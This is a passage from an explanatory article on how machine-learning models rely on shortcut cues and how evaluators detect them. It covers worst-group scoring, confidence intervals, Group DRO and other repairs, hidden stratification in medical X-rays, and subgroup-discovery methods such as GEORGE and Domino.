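Both patterns appeared in 40 people who had learned a ranking of seven pictures. They did better on distant pairs of familiar pictures when the clues were hidden. When the pictures were new and the clues were visible, they did worse on distant pairs and took longer.

The researchers then put the strategies in conflict. They gave 99 other people statements ranking nine animals by weight and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements matched reality for 49 participants and followed a shuffled order for 50. Accuracy was lower in the shuffled group, particularly when the right answer contradicted reality. As distance increased, accuracy rose in the matched group and fell in the shuffled group.

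Here the cue is a remembered ranking, and the intended mechanism is reading the statements. The researchers could test full reversals on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which they trained on many rankings. One ranking appeared in 20 per cent of problems. When the networks answered immediately, they were nearly always right if the statements agreed with this frequent ranking, but did worse than chance on all but neighbouring items if the statements reversed it. Their accuracy improved again when they used reasoning steps, and they needed more steps for items further apart in the ranking.

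Existing language models behaved similarly, though less uniformly. They were more accurate with matching statements than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy on reversed statements in 98 of the 110.

The two strategies also depended on largely separate parts of the small transformers. Erasing the remembered ranking removed the bias on reversed problems but left reasoning mostly intact. Disabling two components that read the statements damaged reasoning but not recall.

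The training data determined which strategies a network acquired. When a few rankings dominated, networks learned to recall. When many were equally common, they learned to reason. Over a broad range in between, they learned both. Large real datasets, with some very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, probably fall in that range. (The researchers taught the small networks to reason with worked examples, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have discovered the method unaided.)

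### Regimes to suspect

An evaluator who has to choose which inputs to examine could start with these:

- Inputs with a weak intended signal and a strong cue, such as a small or half-hidden animal against a large, colourful background.
- Rare combinations, rare appearances and rare classes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a Waterbirds model that at first labelled every bird a land bird, simply because most were. The test examples should be new, since the model may have memorised the ones in its training set.
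- Questions whose answers take many steps. In *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024), language models tended to choose reasoning steps by superficial features, such as words shared with the question, when the goal was far off, and chose more sensibly near it. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained on shortcut-prone questions about what people believe failed on questions with more layers of belief, whether they had learned from worked answers or from rewards.
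- Familiar subjects with unfamiliar facts, especially when the model has to answer without reasoning first.
- Inputs that contain everything the shortcut needs. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) studied networks that predict number sequences in which each term follows from earlier ones. Some used the original formula near the start of a sequence and a shorter one once enough terms were available. Changing the training objective could discourage the shortcut, so its availability is a reason to test for it and not proof that the model uses it.

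## Scoring groups that are known in advance

An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this by recording the cue for every test input and scoring the model separately on inputs where the cue agrees with the label and inputs where it conflicts. The evaluator needs a list of suspected cues and must annotate the inputs for each one, but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

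### Crossing the cue with the label

The evaluator divides the test examples by label and by one or more attributes, such as a photograph's background. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The label is needed because a land background helps a model classify land birds but causes errors on water birds. For each group, the evaluator reports the accuracy, the number of test examples and a confidence interval. The lowest accuracy is called the worst-group accuracy. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) recommends documenting the choices behind such an evaluation, because some of them affect the results and therefore the conclusions.

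The two standard test cases come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). One of them, Waterbirds, places 95 per cent of water birds on water backgrounds and 95 per cent of land birds on land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, and the percentages imply that about 180 show a land bird on water. A model that got every water bird on land wrong could still score 98.8 per cent on images in these proportions.

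The other test case uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model has to tell blond hair from dark, and the cue is gender, since few of the men are blond. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8 per cent on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0 and 41.1 per cent. On the training images, their worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9 per cent for both datasets, because they had memorised the exceptions.

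The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to score. Sagawa and colleagues computed average accuracy by weighting each of the four groups by its share of the training data. A plain average over the same test images would be much lower for the same model, so averages from different papers may not be comparable.

### How far to trust a small cell

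If a model gets 40 of 50 examples right, its accuracy on that group could easily be well above or below 80 per cent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ examples, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 40 of 50, the interval is about 67 to 89 per cent. For 400 of 500, it is 76 to 83.

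A small cell can still give a clear result if the failure is bad enough. In the cow and camel example, the score of 0 out of 20 gives an interval of 0 to 16 per cent. Benchmark scores are reported to more decimal places than their precision justifies. After more tuning, ordinary training scored 47.8 per cent on CelebA's worst group, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which corresponds to only about 180 test photographs and an interval of roughly 41 to 55 per cent.

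Taking the lowest group score biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent on each of twenty groups, and the evaluator tests 50 examples from each. The lowest of the twenty scores will average about 69 per cent, and with a hundred such groups it will average about 65 per cent. There is also a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty groups scores 34 or fewer out of 50, which puts its whole 95 per cent interval below 80 per cent.

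As a precaution, the evaluator can widen the intervals according to the number of groups. With twenty groups, 99.75 per cent intervals keep the chance that any of them misses its true value near 5 per cent. The interval for a score of 34 out of 50 is then 47 to 84 per cent, which no longer excludes 80. The evaluator can also find the worst group in one half of the test data and report that group's score on the other half.

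Statisticians can also pool information across groups by pulling each group's score towards the overall mean:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar a + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(a - \bar a).$$

Here $a$ is the group's score, $\bar a$ is the mean, $\tau$ is the spread of true accuracies across groups, and $\sigma$ is the sampling error of this group's score. If the mean is 80 per cent and $\tau$ is 5 points, a score of 68 per cent becomes 75 for a group of 50 examples and 69 for a group of 500.

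*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that several methods of this kind gave substantially more accurate estimates than scoring each group alone. One of them, structured regression, predicts a group's score from its attributes. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) tested it on language models, with as few as ten examples from some groups, and found that it tended to improve estimates for small groups but not always for larger ones. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes how medical statisticians use similar methods to estimate a treatment's effects in different kinds of patient.

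I would be wary of pooling in a search for shortcuts, however.

The formula assumes that the groups are broadly alike, but a shortcut can make one of them very different. With the same figures, it turns 2 correct answers out of 10 into an estimate of 72 per cent, which would hide the failure the evaluator was looking for. Structured regression can reduce this danger if one of its attributes records whether the cue conflicts with the label.

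### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so 56 images out of 4,795 hardly affect it. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice, the procedure keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales the model's updates by it. The average loss over any mix of the listed groups can't exceed the worst group's loss, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

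Group DRO at first made no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 per cent. Large networks can memorise every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO with none to prioritise. Ending training early or heavily penalising large weights prevented this. Under a heavy penalty, ordinary training fitted the rare groups poorly and scored 21.3 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds, while group DRO scored 84.6 per cent. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, gave small groups more priority and raised group DRO's score to 90.5 per cent.

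The table gives average and worst-group accuracy after fuller tuning. It includes a simpler remedy, which is to draw training examples from every group equally often. It also includes a third dataset, MultiNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The cue in this dataset is a negation word such as "never".

| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
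|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Equal sampling achieved most of Group DRO's gain on images but none of it on text, where some groups were harder to fit than others and group size was a poor guide to which ones needed attention.

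### Repairs with very few conflict examples

Developers choose between versions of a model by scoring them on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their Waterbirds validation set and warned that a skewed one would make tuning noisier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several repairs using skewed validation data.

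They used five image tasks:

- Judging the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
- Recognising smiles, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue.
- Recognising blond hair, with gender as the cue.
- Detecting cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, with each hospital's characteristic colouring as the cue.
- Judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue.

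For each of the first four tasks, Delzer and Bender built two sets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric set, the cue conflicted with the label in 2 per cent of each class, so the four cells held 49, 1, 1 and 49 per cent of the images. In the asymmetric set, one class was split evenly between the two values of the cue and the other was split 98 to 2, so only one cell was rare. Each rare cell had eight training images and two validation images. There were too few follicle images to resample, so they used those unchanged.

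They trained a network on each of the nine sets and kept the version with the highest average accuracy on the validation images. On the test images, the worst-group accuracy of the chosen networks was below 10 per cent in four of the nine cases and 48.1 per cent at best. On the symmetric tissue images, the chosen network had an average validation accuracy of 99.0 per cent but scored 9.2 per cent on its worst test group. The validation images contain the same correlation as the training images, so selecting for average accuracy favours a network that uses the shortcut.

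They then tried five repairs. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each cell. Group DRO retrains the whole network. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks the cue and removes it, while RR-ClArC trains the network to respond less to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

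The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images when the methods that need cue labels had the true ones.

| | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiles, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
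| Hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD was the most consistent and had the highest mean of the four cell accuracies in six of the nine cases. But it lowered the accuracy of the worst group on the asymmetric tissue images, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

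The comparison somewhat favours CFKD, which Bender helped to devise. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. DFR's inventors recommend fresh images, but here it had to reuse training images, usually just 32 of them, and in most cases the network already classified them all correctly. Group DRO likewise started from a network that had already memorised its exceptions. The results are better evidence that repair is possible with eight conflict examples per rare cell than of how the methods rank.

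The settings for each repair were also hard to choose. For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender picked the settings with the highest mean cell accuracy in validation. With two images in a rare cell, one image moves that mean by 12.5 points, and even a score of 2 out of 2 has a Wilson interval of 34 to 100 per cent. On the asymmetric hair task, P-ClArC worked best on test images when applied at the network's sixth layer, but on validation images it scored highest at the first.

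Methods with many settings were probably affected most, since a long search is more likely to find a version that gets both images right by luck. The highest of many noisy scores is biased upward, just as the minimum is biased downward. A developer in this position may gain more from collecting another fifty conflict images than from trying another repair.

### Groups left off the list

Group DRO protects only the groups on its list. Suppose a population has three equally large groups, and ordinary training gives a model that scores 90, 70 and 90 per cent on them. Another model scores 85, 85 and 40 per cent. If the list contains only the first two groups, the second model ranks higher under group DRO because its worst listed score is 85 instead of 70, even though it scores 50 points lower on the third group.

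Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) that some version of this risk always exists. However a population is divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two results. Either the ordinary model is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some model that is optimal for the remaining groups does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary model does.

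The proof starts from the fact that the ordinary model has the lowest possible average loss. Any model with different group losses must therefore be worse on at least one group. Suppose Group DRO with the full list produces such a model, and call the group on which it is worse G. Now remove G from the list. If the best achievable worst-group loss stays the same, the earlier model is still optimal, and it is worse on G. If the best achievable loss falls, the new model must do at least as badly on G as the earlier one did, because otherwise it would have beaten the earlier one on the full list. (When Group DRO with the full list simply reproduces the ordinary model, a similar argument works for the group with the lowest loss.)

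One experiment used generated data with two cues to show how large the harm can be. One cue agreed with the label in the listed groups and disagreed with it in the omitted group, and the other did the reverse. Group DRO gave the omitted group no weight. In twelve settings, it scored 6 to 40 points lower on that group than ordinary training did. The experiment was built to produce this result, so it shows that such harm is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

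Their results on real data are more encouraging for Group DRO. They gave it only one attribute at a time, such as race in a set of chest X-rays or mentions of Muslims in a set of online comments, and then scored it on a wider set of groups. Its worst-group accuracy was still 15 to 28 points above that of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had found something similar on CelebA. When they replaced gender with lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 with the correct groups and 37.8 with ordinary training. An incomplete or inexact list of groups can evidently still raise worst-group accuracy substantially if its groups overlap with the ones that matter, but that overlap isn't guaranteed.

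Gourabathina and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't need any group labels. It gives more weight to examples where the model assigns a low probability to the right answer, finds the main directions in which those examples vary inside the network, and learns a small correction only along those directions. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1 to 90.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 57.6 to 82.8 per cent on CelebA. It works only if the failures are concentrated in a few directions, and it can't restore a feature that the network never learned.

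### What a gap between groups means

Groups can score differently even when the model uses no shortcut and is as accurate as possible. Suppose each patient has either a 5 or a 40 per cent risk of an illness, and a legitimate measurement shows which. The most accurate prediction is "healthy" for everyone, which is right for 95 per cent of low-risk patients and 60 per cent of high-risk ones. If 90 per cent of young patients but only half of old ones are low-risk, accuracy is 91.5 per cent for the young and 77.5 per cent for the old.

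*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that such gaps are normal. The paper examines several ways groups can differ, including in their inputs, in how common the outcome is, and in how inputs relate to outcomes. For each of these differences, even the best possible model may score unequally across groups.

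They suggest a controlled comparison, in which the evaluator reweights the whole population to resemble the group in some respect and then compares scores. In the example, reweighting all the patients so that half are low-risk gives 77.5 per cent, the same score as for the old patients, so the difference in risk explains the gap. On US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance.

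A controlled comparison can also hide a real fault. Pfohl and colleagues point out that when groups differ only in their inputs, even a very poor model passes the comparison, provided it doesn't use group membership. Suppose a model misreads scans that carry a metal token, and one hospital uses the token more often. Reweighting the other hospitals' scans so that tokens are equally common would remove the gap between hospitals, even though the token causes the errors.

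Equal scores are not conclusive either. A watermark that misleads the model on 5 per cent of the images in every listed group lowers all their scores equally. The cow and camel model scored almost the same on close-ups and distant shots, although it used a different mechanism on each. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if the process that selected the test examples biased the groups differently, ordinary group scores and controlled comparisons may both be invalid without explicit assumptions about that process.

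They still recommend keeping ordinary group scores and using controlled comparisons alongside them. A classifier that is right about only 41 per cent of blond men performs badly for that group whether the cause is a shortcut, bad labels or too little data, and this failure is not visible in its average accuracy of 94.8 per cent.

The most informative comparison for a suspected shortcut holds the label fixed and varies only the cue. If a model scores lower on water birds on land than on land birds on land, the reason could be just that water birds are rarer. A gap between water birds on land and water birds on water is much harder to explain without the background, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the backgrounds in themselves. CelebA has no such control, so blond men may also differ from blond women in lighting, hair length or the age of the photograph. Delzer and Bender also note that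 the dataset's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

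## Finding groups that nobody labelled

An evaluator can score a group only if someone has recorded which inputs belong to it. Waterbirds has background labels because its makers pasted the backgrounds in, but a hospital's X-ray archive may have little more than a diagnosis recorded for each image. Researchers can find failing groups in such data by adding labels by hand, reading the model's errors, or running a program that searches for clusters of inputs with many errors.

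### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. A classifier could do badly on one of these kinds without anyone noticing, even with a held-out test set, because the test labels are just as coarse. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

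The first demonstration used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in 20 broad categories, each with five equally common subclasses. A network trained only on the broad categories could score more than 30 points lower on the worst subclass than on its category as a whole. Chance explains only part of the variance between subclasses, because shuffling the subclass labels within each category reduced that variance by 66 per cent on average.

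They also deliberately damaged the data for single subclasses. Removing three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78 to 64 per cent, but accuracy on marine mammals by only 4 points. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong category lowered accuracy on mountains from 90 to 73 per cent, but accuracy on the category that contains them by only 5 points.

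Three sets of X-rays showed the same pattern in medicine.

| Task and measure | All cases | A group that did better | A group that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures, share detected | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90.0% |
| Abnormal bones and joints, AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a chest drain: 0.77 |

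The hip model had an overall AUC of 0.994, yet it missed one in ten subtle fractures. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they hardly affected the overall AUC.

Visibility and label quality explain the bone results better than rarity does. Metal implants made up only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases, but metal stands out on an X-ray. Degenerative joint disease made up 43 per cent, but its signs are faint, and the original labels had marked only 60 per cent of such cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from many mislabelled examples.

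The third row has become the standard medical example of a shortcut. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewing a model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He labelled the drains throughout the test set and found that 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model did much worse on the cases without a drain, which are the patients who still need a diagnosis.

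The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 probably overstates the shortcut's effect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small, untreated pneumothoraces are so faint that radiologists often miss them, so the cases without drains may also be harder to detect. X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax would provide better evidence. If the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax in many of those, faintness could not explain the errors.

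They conclude that a model can do badly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor, its distinguishing features are subtle, or it lacks a cue that the model relies on. They also compare three ways of finding such subgroups.

- *Schema completion* means listing more subclasses in advance and labelling the test data with them, as they did for hips and bones. It is thorough but slow, and it misses any subclass that the author of the list didn't think of.
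- *Error auditing* means looking through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the drains came to light. The auditor doesn't need a list but does have to recognise the pattern, and may not do so when a group is rare.
- *Algorithmic measurement* means letting a program group the inputs and compare error rates. It takes less expert time, but it works only if the important groups are separable in the features that the program uses.

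### A model without the gap

A year later, a commercial model did as well on X-rays without drains as on those with them. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, which was trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the test set of 2,557 X-ray studies.

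The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a form in which the organs in the middle of the chest shift to one side. Among patients without a drain, the AUCs were slightly higher, at 0.986 and 0.998. Seah and colleagues also tested the model separately on patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. They called performance in a group "non-inferior" if they could rule out an AUC more than 0.05 below the overall figure, and the model met this criterion in every group.

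That margin is generous for a model this good, since an AUC of 0.93 would mean over three times as many wrongly ordered pairs as an AUC of 0.981. But the result for drains doesn't depend on the margin. For simple pneumothorax, the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.002.

Why this model had no gap is less clear. Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels. They note that the largest drop, to 0.968, came in patients who were not upright, the only group whose defining feature was not among the 124 findings. As they acknowledge, though, pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients, and the model's high overall accuracy may have made it less dependent on cues. Testing their explanation would require training the same network on the same X-rays with only the pneumothorax label.

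The test patients also came from the same population as the training patients, so the study doesn't show that the model would do as well elsewhere. Annalise.ai, the company that sells the model, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it or were on secondment to it. (One of the other two was Luke Oakden-Rayner, who declared no competing interests.)

### How subgroup discovery works

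Programs that search for failing groups mostly follow the same steps:

1. Embed the inputs, which means turning each one into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.
2. Cluster the embeddings, often together with the right answers and the model's answers.
3. Describe what the inputs in each badly scored cluster have in common.
4. Confirm on fresh data that the model does badly on inputs that fit the description.

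Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version. They used the activity in the model's last hidden layer as the embedding, split each class into two to five clusters, and selected pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error one. The method failed on the bone X-rays, where metal implants were almost equally common in both clusters.

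In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into an algorithm called GEORGE. They explain why a model's own features should reveal the groups it fails on. The model's final answer depends only on those features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the feature distributions differ, and a larger gap means that they differ more.

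The argument guarantees that a difference exists, but a clustering program may not find it. Standard methods tended to miss small clusters, which were often the rare groups with low accuracy. GEORGE therefore splits each class into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the ones that look spurious. The type of network also affects whether clusters form. *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, a 2020 paper by the same researchers (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues), shows that handwritten digits form separate clusters in the features of a simple convolutional network, but not in those of a network without convolutions.

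On Waterbirds, GEORGE always found a cluster containing at least 91 per cent of the water birds on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19 per cent of the cluster. Because of this dilution, an evaluator would have detected the failure but underestimated it. Overall accuracy was 97.3 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent on the worst cluster and 63.3 per cent on the worst true group. An evaluator would also have underestimated the failure on CelebA, where accuracy was 56.7 per cent on the worst cluster and 40.3 per cent on blond men.

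Even impure clusters can help repair a model. Sohoni and colleagues used them as the groups in group DRO, which trains for the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent on CelebA. When they instead clustered features from a network trained on a large, general image collection, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 87.3 per cent, close to the 89.3 per cent they got with the true groups. But on the other datasets, those features gave worse results than the model's own.

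### Domino's mixture model

GEORGE clusters within each class and checks the error rates afterwards. Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, takes the errors into account while it forms the clusters. Simply adding each example's loss to its embedding didn't work well, probably because one extra number has little influence among hundreds. Domino instead treats the embedding, the right answer and the model's answer as three separate pieces of evidence about which cluster an example belongs to. It looks for the clusters that maximise

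$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of examples in cluster $j$. Within each cluster, the embedding $z_i$ follows a normal distribution with a centre and spread specific to that cluster. Each cluster also has its own probabilities for the label $y_i$ and for the model's answer $\hat y_i$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the label and the model's answer count relative to the embedding.

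Take a photograph of a camel on grass that a model labels "cow". Suppose there are two equally large clusters, and "cow" makes up 95 per cent of the model's answers in both. In cluster A, 95 per cent of the animals really are cows. In cluster B, only 5 per cent are. The photograph's embedding fits A twice as well as B. With $\gamma = 0$, only the embedding counts, and the photograph belongs to A with a probability of 67 per cent. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights are

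$$A:\; 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095, \qquad B:\; 1 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025,$$

so it belongs to B with a probability of 90 per cent. The mistaken camels now gather in one cluster.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns the ones in which the model's answers overall differ most from the labels. Cluster B would rank near the top, because the model answers "cow" for 95 per cent of the animals in it, but only 5 per cent are cows.

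To describe a cluster, Domino uses an embedding that places pictures and phrases in the same space. For photographs, the embedding comes from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with text. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and returns the phrase closest to what remains. Without the subtraction, the description of cluster B might be "camel" instead of "grass".

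Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 models, each with at least one known failing group. They had caused the failures by making a group rare, giving it noisy labels, or correlating the label with another attribute. Domino found the group in 36 per cent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the cause of the failure. Those are good results for a search through thousands of phrases, but Domino still missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that finding no failing groups could give a false sense of security.

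Domino did comparatively poorly where the label was correlated with another attribute, which is how shortcuts arise. On photographs with such a correlation, it did worse than a far simpler method that sorts the examples by label and by the model's answer and treats each combination as a group. This is probably because a shortcut fails on conflict inputs, so the model's false positives and false negatives are mostly inputs of that kind. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut should probably read through those two groups before trying a more elaborate method.

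A model has to represent any cue it relies on, so its own features were also nearly as good as CLIP's in these cases, though they were much worse for rare or mislabelled groups.

### Confirming a cluster

As with listed groups, some clusters will score badly by chance, so evaluators should form the clusters on one set of data and score them on another.

Checking a cluster's accuracy on new data isn't enough if the method uses the model's answers to decide where new examples belong. With a very large $\gamma$, Domino's clusters become combinations of label and model answer. A cluster of camels mistaken for cows will then have an accuracy of zero on any new data, because the method puts only mistaken camels into it. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning new examples to clusters using only their embeddings. A stricter test is to collect new photographs that fit the cluster's description,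 such as "camels on grass", and see whether the model fails on them.

### Discovered groups compared with age and sex

Hospitals that check a model by subgroup normally use whatever patient data they have on record, such as age and sex. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues asked whether discovered subgroups would reveal larger performance gaps than recorded ones. They used a version of Domino without the term for the correct label, so that it could also group patients who had not yet been diagnosed. It formed 15 clusters on validation images and then assigned the test images to them.

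The researchers first tried the method on X-rays with two artificial cues, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, both more common in images with the disease. Scoring the model on groups defined only by the lines missed most of the harm caused by the tag. The method's clusters separated the combinations of the two cues, and the accuracy measured in each cluster was close to the true accuracy for that combination, even though the method had no labels for either cue. In one run, a cluster matched none of the combinations, perhaps because the model also had flaws that the researchers hadn't introduced.

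There was no such answer key for the real images. For chest X-rays, discovery repeatedly found groups that the patient records did not reveal, with accuracy below 60 per cent. For skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5 per cent of the time, so the model must have classified nearly all the benign ones as malignant.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) analysed the same chest X-rays in more detail in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They examined a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 test images from an unusually well-documented collection. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 per cent across 15 discovered groups, and from 80 to 94 per cent across 17 groups defined by sex, age, race, body mass index, type of X-ray view and other records. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts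 that the model detected, ranged from 10 to 98 per cent across the discovered groups and from 39 to 60 per cent across the others.

These figures probably make discovery look much better than it is, because the clustering used the model's own answers. The worst group, A5, mostly contains images in which the model reported an enlarged heart. Such a group is bound to have very high sensitivity (here 98 per cent) and very low specificity, the share of healthy hearts that the model correctly clears (here 2 per cent). A5's accuracy of 61 per cent is roughly the share of its positive reports that were right. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that this share was just under 60 per cent over the whole test set. A5 is therefore no worse than the model's positive reports in general, and its patients don't seem to be of a special kind.

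Without A5, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 76 to 92 per cent, a spread of 16 points compared with 14 for the patient records. (The skin-lesion group may have a similar explanation, since a model that looks for something rare will be wrong about most of what it flags.)

Some other groups give better clues about shortcuts. In A10, where accuracy was 76 per cent, many patients had pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model with group DRO, using membership of A10 as the group label. Class-averaged accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent. This is consistent with the model having relied on pacemakers, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the rise could be due to chance.

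Group A0 shows why descriptions need checking. It contained unusually many men with a high BMI, and the model detected only 10 per cent of the enlarged hearts in it. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a doctor for manual assessment. But the model detected 48 per cent of enlarged hearts in men generally and 47 per cent in people with a BMI above 40, about the same as in everyone. Being a heavy man is therefore unlikely to be why the model misses a patient's enlarged heart, and a rule based on it would probably flag many of the wrong people.

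Some groups had no clear description. Two had nearly the same profile in the patient records but differed in accuracy by 6 points. The groups also depended on the embedding, although the size of the gaps hardly changed. Features from CLIP produced no groups associated with lung disease, while features from BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on medical images and text, produced four. Any one list of clusters therefore includes only some of a model's failures.

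### When the records are missing

Clusters can be hard to interpret, and many hospitals can't compare them with patient records because the records are incomplete. CAPRA, a method from *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026), keeps the familiar categories and estimates them from the images.

CAPRA needs a small set of images with full records. It trains a predictor for each attribute, such as age band, sex, camera or image quality. It then uses the small set to correct the predictors' confidence. If only 70 per cent of the images that a predictor calls "poor quality" really are poor, the probability comes down accordingly. Finally, it weights each attribute in proportion to

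$$u_k \, \Delta_k,$$

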